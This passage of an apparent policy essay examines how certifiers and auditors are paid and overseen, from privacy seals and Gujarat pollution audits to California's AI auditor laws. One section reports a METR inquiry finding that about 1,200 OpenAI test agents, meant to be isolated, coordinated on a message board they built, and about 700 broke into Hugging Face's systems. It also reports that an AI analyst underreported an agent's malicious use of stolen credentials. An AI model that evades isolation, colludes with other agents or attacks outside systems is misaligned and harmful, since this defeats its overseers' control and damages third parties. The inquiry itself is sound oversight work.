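TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. The failure rate alone doesn't show how many certified sites were sound, because that depends on how many applicants were sound. If 70% of applicants were sound and 95% of those passed, a 12% failure rate would mean that 76% of certified sites were sound. If 90% of applicants were sound, the same rates would mean 97%. The point about changes is stronger, because a bad site may improve to get a seal and still be worse than average. Edelman's comparison cannot detect such an improvement, but a shopper who sees the seal wants to know how the site behaves now.

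TRUSTe could also object that SiteAdvisor measured the wrong thing. TRUSTe's privacy rules did not restrict spyware or the number of emails a site sent, so many of the 50 sites may have met its criteria. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same gap between its criteria and what readers infer from them.

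Even on privacy, TRUSTe rarely acted against its members. From 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet, but New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the details of 7.2 million users in violation of its own privacy policy.

The US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. In November 2014 it announced a settlement with TRUSTe, alleging that the company had told the public it re-checked every certified business each year but had skipped more than 1,000 of those checks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The commission treated the missed checks as deception and did not accuse TRUSTe of setting its standards too low, so a certifier with weak criteria could have avoided the same charge by carrying out every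 annual check.

### The allegations against Delve

The evidence available to a certifier limits how strict it can be, and companies increasingly use software to prepare that evidence. Delve, a start-up once valued at $300 million, sold such software to companies that wanted ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports. ISO 27001 is the information-security counterpart of ISO 42001. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security.

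In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous author who claimed to be a former client of Delve, published *Delve*, a long post accusing the company of selling fake compliance. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the author alleged that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved it without proper checks. Delve denied this, saying that independent auditors issue the reports and that what the author called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that in April the company's founders called the posts "a coordinated smear campaign".

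Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and some customers said they were moving to rivals. Neither step proves the allegations. Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) still described them as allegations in May, and none of this reporting mentions a finding by a court or regulator.

If the main allegation is true, the evidence was written before anyone looked at the company, so sound and unsound applicants were equally likely to pass. By Bayes' rule, a buyer who thought an applicant was 70% likely to be sound should still think so after seeing the report. The allegations concern security reports, not AI certificates, but an ISO 42001 auditor also relies on policies, logs and training records that a client can generate with software.

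Accountants were worried about this market before the allegations appeared. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, practitioners warned that vendors promising faster and cheaper reports could damage the credibility of all such reports. The profession's main safeguard is peer review, in which accounting firms inspect one another's work. Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, a security vendor's post, notes that a new firm can sell reports before anyone has reviewed its work. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has since advised reviewers on the risks of SOC 2 work, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

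### Certifiers that turn applicants away

BBBOnline, a rival of TRUSTe, ran a stricter privacy seal. BBBOnline belonged to the Better Business Bureau, an American network of local organisations that handle complaints about businesses. An applicant had to be a member of its local bureau with a satisfactory complaints record, and had to meet about three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices. Three of the 287 certified sites in Edelman's data (1%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of other sites, although a difference of this size could be due to chance.

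Both organisations charged the sites they certified, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnline, so applicant fees cannot fully explain TRUSTe's leniency. Edelman attributes BBBOnline's careful checks to its local evaluators and its tradition of self-regulation, but those checks also made the seal slow to obtain. BBBOnline had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. Its less demanding "reliability" seal had around 50,000 members, which were somewhat less trustworthy. A company that wants a badge for its website is therefore better off buying the easier seal.

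Certification is more likely to be strict when someone who relies on the result would lose money if it were wrong. Fire insurers financed Underwriters Laboratories, a testing laboratory founded in Chicago in 1894, because they had to pay when faulty electrical equipment burned a building down. The laboratory also had an easier job than an AI auditor, since engineers can test on a workbench whether a device overheats.

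A large buyer can play a similar part. If the retailer expected to lose money from bad hires, it could require the CV vendor to supply test results and compare them with how its recruits performed. It would then have its own evidence on whether certified vendors were better than the rest, and could stop paying extra for a certificate if it made no difference.

### Certificates with an insurer behind them

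Some companies are trying to bring insurers into AI certification. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, has agents audited against it and offers insurance for harm the agents cause. An insurer that pays when a certified agent fails has a reason to want strict tests and to correct them after each claim. The scheme is too new for anyone to learn much from claims about the quality of the certificates.

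Certifiers themselves carry different insurance. The draft of 42006 requires them to hold liability insurance or something equivalent, but specifies that this is not product liability insurance. An insurer that covers only mistakes in certifying a management system has little reason to test the CV tool.

Saparning proposes a certificate that an insurer or regulator could read automatically before allowing a system to operate. An assessor would score each use of a system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. The system would pass only if its lowest score reached the threshold for that use and country. With a threshold of 60, a system scoring 90, 85, 80, 75 and 55 would fail, even though its average is 77. Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, lets a low score in one section offset a high one in another. The certificate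 would expire, and the issuer could revoke it after a serious incident.

The proposal is only a design, and its formula has a flaw. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a harmless system would score low and be refused unless the scale were reversed. The larger problem is the threshold, which Saparning leaves to each jurisdiction. For most uses of AI, no jurisdiction has set one. An insurer could set its own, but would choose the level at which premiums cover the claims it expects to pay.

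For some products that level would protect the public fairly well, because the people who are harmed know it and can claim compensation. But a woman whom the CV tool rejects may never learn that software scored her, let alone that women pass at 0.70 times the men's rate, so she is unlikely to sue. The retailer and its insurer therefore lose little and have little reason to demand a stricter certificate unless the law makes such claims easier to bring.

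## Who pays the auditor, and how payment changes the findings

An auditor paid by the organization it audits has a financial reason to overlook failures, which the risk of exposure may or may not outweigh. But the fee doesn't determine the findings, as BBBOnline's strictness showed.

### When leniency pays

Suppose an auditor finds that a client's system fails, and expects that reporting this may send the client to a competitor. Let g be the amount by which a lenient report raises the chance of keeping the client, and V the value of that client's future fees. Let d be the chance that someone detects the leniency, and L the auditor's loss if that happens, including penalties and lost reputation. An auditor who cares only about money will be lenient when

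g × V > d × L

If leniency raises the chance of keeping the client from 40% to 90%, g is 0.5. With future fees of $2 million, a lenient report is worth $1 million. If the chance of detection is 5% and the loss would be $10 million, the expected cost is $500,000, so the auditor gains by being lenient. To deter this auditor, the chance of detection has to exceed 10% or the loss has to exceed $20 million. A regulator can also reduce the gain from leniency. If the client had no say in who audits it next year, g would be zero and an honest report would not reduce the auditor's expected fees.

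The chance of detection can be very low, as New York City's weak checks on its hiring-tool audits showed.

The inequality leaves out two things that make leniency more attractive. An auditor who has decided on the result in advance can save money by skipping the work. Auditees also choose their auditors and may prefer one known to be easy to please, so a reputation for honesty isn't always an advantage. Many auditors care about more than money, so the inequality describes the pressure on them, not what each will do.

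### Shopping for a pass

A vendor can get a false pass even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 0.2 chance of mistakenly passing an unsound system, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that five auditors all fail it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so a vendor willing to try up to five has a 67% chance of at least one pass. It can then publish the pass and keep quiet about the failures. With stricter auditors, each with a 0.05 chance of error, the vendor would still have a 23% chance of a pass in five attempts.

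Real auditors' mistakes are correlated. If two auditors use the same test data, the second will probably miss whatever the first missed, so the vendor gains little from further audits. But auditors differ in strictness, and clients can learn which ones are lenient. Raji and colleagues cite studies in which car owners who could choose their inspector favoured lenient ones and tended not to return to emissions-testing stations that had failed their cars.

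A regulator could make it harder for companies to shop for a favorable audit by requiring them to register each audit before it starts and disclose the result. It could also choose the auditor itself. New York's hiring law requires neither measure.

Auditors can also choose which body certifies their own competence. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, noted that two associations already offered certificates that included training in AI auditing. They expected more to follow and to compete by making their programmes cheaper and faster. They based this forecast on the profit motive and gave no evidence that standards had yet fallen. They wanted governments to set minimum requirements.

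### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to be audited every year. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the plant and the regulator.

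The system was strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for inaccurate reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800, but auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants outside the reform that disclosed a payment had paid about $480 on average, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

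The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions, and researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed audit system. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors received $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

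Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reports with reality in both groups:

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit (all pollutants)** | 29% | About 5% |
| **Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit** | 73% | 39% |
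| **Repeat particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit** | 19% | 14% |

The limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 93% of plants met it, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had mostly reported figures just under the limit, presumably because a plant that narrowly complies attracts less attention than one that seems very clean. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

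Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more violations in the reformed one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement. This is also evidence against a view in the research on auditing that auditors who are deeply involved with their clients are psychologically unable to be impartial.

The plants also polluted less under the reform. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of that gap, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

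The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations. It responded with a closure warning or a utility cut-off less than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. The dirtiest plants were therefore the most likely to be punished after an honest report, and they cut their pollution the most, but many remained above the limit.

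The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The changes also seem to depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep making up readings, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business.

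Roughly 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit each year, a problem the reform did not solve. The study lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people who repeat the measurements might start colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform had a net benefit of about $6,000 per plant, but call their figures far from definitive.

Gujarat already had legal limits on pollution before the experiment, and in the previous year its regulator had cut off water or power at least once to about one in ten of the plants that submitted audits. The experiment therefore shows how to make audits honest, but it is not evidence that audits can replace legal limits.

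Setting a limit makes the auditor's independence more important, because it gives the client a reason to want a false reading. If New York required a ratio of at least 0.80 but still let employers choose and pay their auditors, Gujarat's experience suggests that many reports would show ratios just above 0.80.

### Credit ratings and Arthur Andersen

Companies that issue bonds usually pay an agency to rate them, although investors are the ones who rely on the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the inequality predicts for a larger V. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which agencies would receive their fees upfront. Upfront payment stops an issuer from withholding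 the fee for a rating it dislikes, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

Defenders of client-paid audits reply that a well-known firm has too much to lose by cheating, but the case of Arthur Andersen suggests that reputation is not always enough. There is some support for the defenders' argument even in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Andersen, which collapsed in 2002, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and sold the energy company Enron both audits and consulting. As Raji and colleagues recount, those fees, and the fear of losing them, are widely thought to have contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion.

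Few regulators could threaten an auditor with a larger loss than that. But even a huge potential loss deters only the people who expect to bear it. The people who approved Enron's accounts may have thought exposure unlikely, or the partners closest to Enron may have gained from its fees while the risk fell on the whole firm.

### An inquiry run on OpenAI's credits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to spend six days on its premises. Two were from METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the third was from Redwood Research, working under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated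 on a message board they created. About 700 of them joined the attack.

METR took no payment for this work, but OpenAI supplied it with free AI models, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of credits. The team needed the models to get through the evidence, which included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Stan (2026) reported on the credits alongside California's SB 813 in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

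Credits are a weaker incentive than cash because METR can't pay salaries with them. They still made the inquiry dependent on the company it was examining, and they affected its method. The team relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, at least 122 of which came from agents running on that same model. METR warns that its AI analysts were often unreliable. One described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the act was malicious, though METR found no specific evidence that the omission was deliberate. With $400,000 of its own, METR could have paid to use a competitor's models to check the analysis, but OpenAI would still have had to give those models access to its confidential transcripts.

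OpenAI also had non-financial influence over the inquiry. It agreed the seven questions with METR, and these did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also says it knew the inquiry might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

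In the inequality, V was METR's future access. METR presumably wants that access for public-spirited reasons, since it can't warn people about systems it never sees. That motive is more admirable than wanting fees, but it puts similar pressure on the report.

METR has been unusually open about how its arrangements with AI companies affect what it publishes. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. However, each could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It acknowledges that the exercise was not designed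 to provide robust accountability. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says it has not meant to claim that it has audited anything.

METR is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Before METR adopted that last rule, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to such donations within limits and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Barnes also explained that METR needs researchers who could work for the developers instead, so it has to raise enough in donations to compete with fast-rising pay.

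Readers disagreed about the value of the Hugging Face inquiry. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter praised the researchers' work but denied that the report was independent "in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. The commenter wanted investigators to have the powers of the US agency that examines transport accidents. Others pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice for more data, and said that a limited outside report was much better than the company's account alone.

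The published findings are embarrassing enough to OpenAI that the inquiry was clearly not a whitewash. But without the drafts, readers can't judge how much METR's concern for future access softened the report.

### What each remedy fixes and costs

Five remedies come up most often, and each works on a different part of the problem:

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
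| **Pooled funding** | The client can't withhold the fee or bargain it down | Someone must set the fee, and a low one encourages shoddy work |
| **Random assignment** | The client can't shop, and leniency wins no repeat business | The auditor may lack the right expertise |
| **Rotation** | The auditor has less time to grow close to the client | Each new auditor must learn the client's systems |
| **Ban on consulting** | The auditor has no other sales to protect | The audit fee still depends on the client |
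| **Public funding** | The auditor needs no company money | Taxpayers pay, and budgets can shrink |

Rotation looks weak on its own. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three years at a plant, and 29% of readings were still false. An auditor who must soon leave one client needs to win another, and a reputation for leniency helps. Familiarity still matters. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. In American accounting, where the law requires the lead partner on an audit to rotate, one study found few benefits overall, but companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change, which suggests that new partners notice old errors.

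The case for banning auditors from consulting is stronger. Financial auditors produced worse audits when their clients seemed willing to buy other services from them, and advisers on executive pay recommended higher salaries when they also sold the company other services. However, another study found that the prospect of further sales did not affect the quality of expert reports for takeover targets. A ban is also relatively easy to check, because a regulator can look at contracts without judging the audit. But in a field as small as AI auditing, firms that earn more from advice than from audits might stop auditing.

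Pooled funding and random assignment work better together than separately. If a fund pays the auditor but the client still chooses it, the client can reward leniency by hiring the same auditor again. If a regulator assigns the auditor but the client and auditor negotiate the fee, the client can push the fee below the cost of doing the work. Few people have tried combining the two measures. When Duflo and colleagues published their experiment, the audited party hired its own auditor in every market they knew of.

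Legal mandates and professional oversight don't remove the need for such changes. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) calls for mandatory audits by professionals who follow set standards under government oversight. Gujarat's ordinary system had a mandate, qualified auditors, a standard report format and a regulator with the power to decertify, but almost nobody repeated the measurements.

The Gujarat approach would suit audits of hiring tools well. Calculating an impact ratio takes little specialist knowledge, so a city could charge each employer a fixed fee, assign an auditor from a list and have a second auditor recalculate one audit in five from the original logs. If the second auditor always caught a false report, the chance of detection in the earlier example would rise from 5% to 20%, and the expected cost of leniency from $500,000 to $2 million, twice what the auditor stood to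 gain. The employer would have to keep the logs and a record of the tool's version, because recalculating with different data would prove little.

Random assignment would achieve less with the most capable models, because few organisations can examine them and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year when auditors need this time. Pooled or public money could pay for computing and salaries. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and would bar developers from paying the auditor at the top two. But a government that pays the auditor may not welcome unfavourable findings about a company it regards as a national asset.

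Only a legal right to the evidence, not any of this money, would have got METR into OpenAI's offices or let it publish what OpenAI wanted to redact. Such a right would also have reduced the pressure METR describes, because an investigator that has one doesn't need the company to invite it back.

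## Who oversees the auditor, and what a passed audit counts for in court

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate private assessors of AI systems as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 requires some AI auditors to join a public register. The laws deal with who checks an auditor's work and what a company gains from an audit when someone sues it over harm from its system. They do not give auditors a legal right to evidence.

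### SB 813's route from immunity to evidence

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. In March, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced its contents with a plan for certifying AI systems. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the later versions, which differ in who sets the standard and in what a pass is worth in court:

| Version | Who approves assessors | Who sets the standard | Effect in a lawsuit |
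|---|---|---|---|
| **March 2025** | Attorney general | Each assessor, in a plan the attorney general may not modify | Full defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| **May 2025** | Attorney general | Each assessor, within minimum requirements for its plan | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| **January 2026** | New state commission | Each assessor, including its own definition of acceptable risk | None stated |
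| **June 2026** | State agency, using a commission's criteria | The commission, at two levels | None stated; evidence from July |
| **Enacted** | Government Operations Agency | Nobody, though working groups help identify standards | Evidence, but not conclusive |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the March 2025 version of the bill as "near total immunity". In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held the company or the software's developer liable. The committee also predicted that companies using certified systems would avoid examining them, because anything they learned might help prove that they had caused harm on purpose. It expected certifiers to compete for clients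 by lowering their standards.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of reasonable care that a claimant could rebut, and to limit it to developers. That version stalled in May 2025. He revived the bill in January 2026 without the liability protection. Under the revived bill, each organisation applying to be an assessor would have proposed its own definition of acceptable risk, with measurements and target levels, so an assessor could have set the standard that its paying clients had to meet.

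Under the June version of the bill, a new public commission would have written two kinds of standard, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A minimum compliance standard would have tested whether a system met the requirements of California law. An advanced safety standard would have tested whether it substantially exceeded them and kept its risks at an appropriate level, given its purpose and the people it affected. Ordinary auditors could have applied the first, and IVOs would have specialised in the second. In July the committee added that the advanced standards must contain "objective and clearly defined criteria".

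Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards. The Assembly's appropriations committee had estimated that they would bring ongoing costs, probably of tens of millions of dollars. Six days after the amendments, the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate agreed by 37 to 0.

### What the enacted SB 813 requires

California's Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's internal administration, has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of its clients' control.

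An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. This rule prohibits a bonus for a pass, but an IVO that wants repeat business is still under pressure to pass the client, since the client chooses the IVO.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. The grounds it has to consider are:

- failing to follow appropriate standards
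- misrepresenting facts in an application or audit report
- conflicts of interest
- poor records
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- cybersecurity lapses

The law gives the agency few ways to discover any of these. Each IVO must send it a yearly report that covers methods, funding and governance but not findings. The January 2026 version would have made IVOs report the combined results of their assessments, the fixes they had ordered and whether clients had made them.

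The text sets a January 2028 deadline for the rules but none for designating the first IVO, though Stan reported that the state must certify IVOs by that date. An IVO's first report is due no sooner than a year after its designation, so the legislature may not see one until 2029 or later.

No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under "a standard identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause does not mention the audit's result, though lawyers on both sides will presumably argue about that too. The July version referred to standards that the commission had "published". The Business Software Alliance complained that, with the commission gone, the bill did not specify who identifies a standard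 or how a court should decide whether one applies.

### Who has to register under AB 1405

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law. This is narrower than the ban on all unregistered AI audits described in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. An auditor who checks whether the CV vendor's controls keep it within California's discrimination law would have to register. A laboratory that tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon probably would not, because it is examining the model, not the developer's legal compliance.

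The duty to register is nevertheless broader than it was in the 2025 bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, that bill covered only audits required by state statute. California had hardly any such statutes, so hardly anyone would have had to register. The final law also covers voluntary audits of legal compliance.

To register, an auditor supplies its business details, the California laws it audits against, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words and an operating procedure that names the standards it uses. It does not have to pass an exam or show minimum experience. Once registered, it must keep its audit files for at least ten years. It may not audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was employed by the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Its reports must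 list anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess and any serious gaps in the access it had. A reader could use that list to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the client.

The bill's limits on auditors taking jobs with their clients became weaker as it progressed. A 2025 version would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit.

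The agency may investigate when it receives a report of a violation. It can remove an auditor from the register, after notice and a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. The law specifies no fine. A client that bought a lenient audit has no reason to complain, and an applicant the CV tool rejected will probably never see the report. The auditor's employees are the most likely to know about misconduct and report it, and the law forbids retaliation against them. Accountants can largely follow their profession's existing rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

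Even this limited oversight may be expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of the earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year, based on the agency's estimate. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered that cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which would force many small auditors out. The state will probably have to pay part of the cost or spend less on the register.

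### Approving assessors before deciding what they assess

Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, thinks governments should approve competing assessors instead of fixing tests in law. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, supported a federal bill by arguing that the technology moves too fast for perfect rules, and said Fathom wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations, according to its *Open Letter*. But it did have an interest in SB 813, as it told the Senate committee in 2025 that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as a certifier.

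Anthropic supported the final bill as a way for qualified outsiders to "check the homework" of AI developers. OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement but called California's laws a step in the right direction, CIO Dive reported. Encode, an AI safety group, also backed the bill when it passed. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, had praised the bill in July because its standing commission could update safety standards without new legislation, but the August amendments removed that commission.

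Business groups had objected to the commission too. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not know enough to set standards for fields as different as health care, finance and transport. TechNet, a technology trade group, warned that companies would face conflicting standards from different states.

The Business Software Alliance welcomed the commission's removal but still opposed the bill. It argued that California was approving assessors before deciding what they should assess. It also objected that applicants need no minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods, even though customers and courts may trust a state designation.

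The objection is strong where it concerns competence. An agency cannot judge whether an applicant measures risk well until it decides which risks matter and how accurate the measurements must be. An organisation good at auditing hiring tools may know little about cyberattacks, yet SB 813 creates one title for both. The agency could reduce this confusion by stating which kinds of system each IVO is qualified to assess.

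The objection is weaker as a reason to wait. By July 2026, California had enacted no bill requiring independent audits of AI systems, despite several attempts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, which standards auditors must use and how to hold them accountable. It cited a letter from the Chamber, TechNet and two other groups complaining that AI auditing was almost non-existent and lacked such rules. Waiting to approve auditors until the law requires audits could therefore delay both. The June version was meant to avoid this problem by creating standards and approving assessors together. The August amendments removed the standards, which strengthened the alliance's remaining objection.

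Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations. She considered the California laws a small step towards one.

Virginia has chosen to study independent verification organisations (IVOs) before licensing any. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed HB 797 in April 2026, after votes of 84–14 and 40–0. According to Fathom (2026), the law directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate a framework for IVOs. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027, so Virginia still has time to decide what its assessors should measure. Connecticut has authorised a pilot programme, and proposals in Congress would license IVOs nationally. Illinois began instead by requiring the largest frontier developers to undergo audits.

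### How the United States inspects financial auditors

A public register lists who sells audits. A licence also keeps out people who can't show they are competent. SB 813's designation is weaker than a licence because an organisation can assess AI systems without it. But registers and licences reveal little about how well a particular audit was done. An overseer has to inspect the auditor's files to find that out, and it needs the power to discipline auditors whose work is poor.

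US states license individual accountants, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit public companies. A firm must register with the PCAOB before it audits a public company and must follow the board's auditing standards. Each year the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and it inspects most smaller firms at least once every three years.

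Inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board choose a sample of finished audits, read the files and question the people who did the work to check whether the auditor collected enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2024 they found that auditors had not done so in about 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% the year before. Those figures overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors choose many of the riskier ones. A poorly supported opinion can also turn out to be correct. Still, each of these audits had ended in a signed opinion, and investors could not have seen the weakness by reading it.

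The PCAOB can fine auditors, bar them from auditing public companies and cancel a firm's registration. Public companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so the audit firms it inspects can't cut its budget by leaving. The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the clients, but it keeps criticism of a firm's internal quality controls confidential if the firm corrects the problem within a year.

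Inspections also depend on auditors not knowing which files the inspectors will choose. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former PCAOB employees helped people at KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, obtain confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reviewed and added to some of those files before the inspectors arrived. The firm agreed to pay a $50 million penalty in 2019.

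California could build something similar on AB 1405. Auditors will have to keep ten years of files, and the agency can adopt further professional standards. It could use that power to require registered auditors to open a random sample of files to inspectors each year, though it might need clearer authority from the legislature. Inspectors would also need standards to judge the files against. Without such standards, they could check that an auditor had recorded and followed a method, but would have difficulty showing that the method was inadequate.

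### The breast implants that passed inspection

People injured by an auditor's mistakes may sue it even if no regulator has scrutinized it. The most important European case on this concerns breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP).

PIP's breast implants went to an estimated 300,000 women or more around the world. For years the company filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone that regulators had not approved. EU law required a private certifier, called a notified body, to assess the maker's quality system, and PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit and never tested the implants or read PIP's business records. PIP's staff hid the unapproved silicone before the visits. French health inspectors found it in 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures.

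Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that the certifier would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court agreed that certification exists to protect patients, but held that when patients can claim compensation from a certifier depends on each country's law.

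National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, in a case other women had brought.

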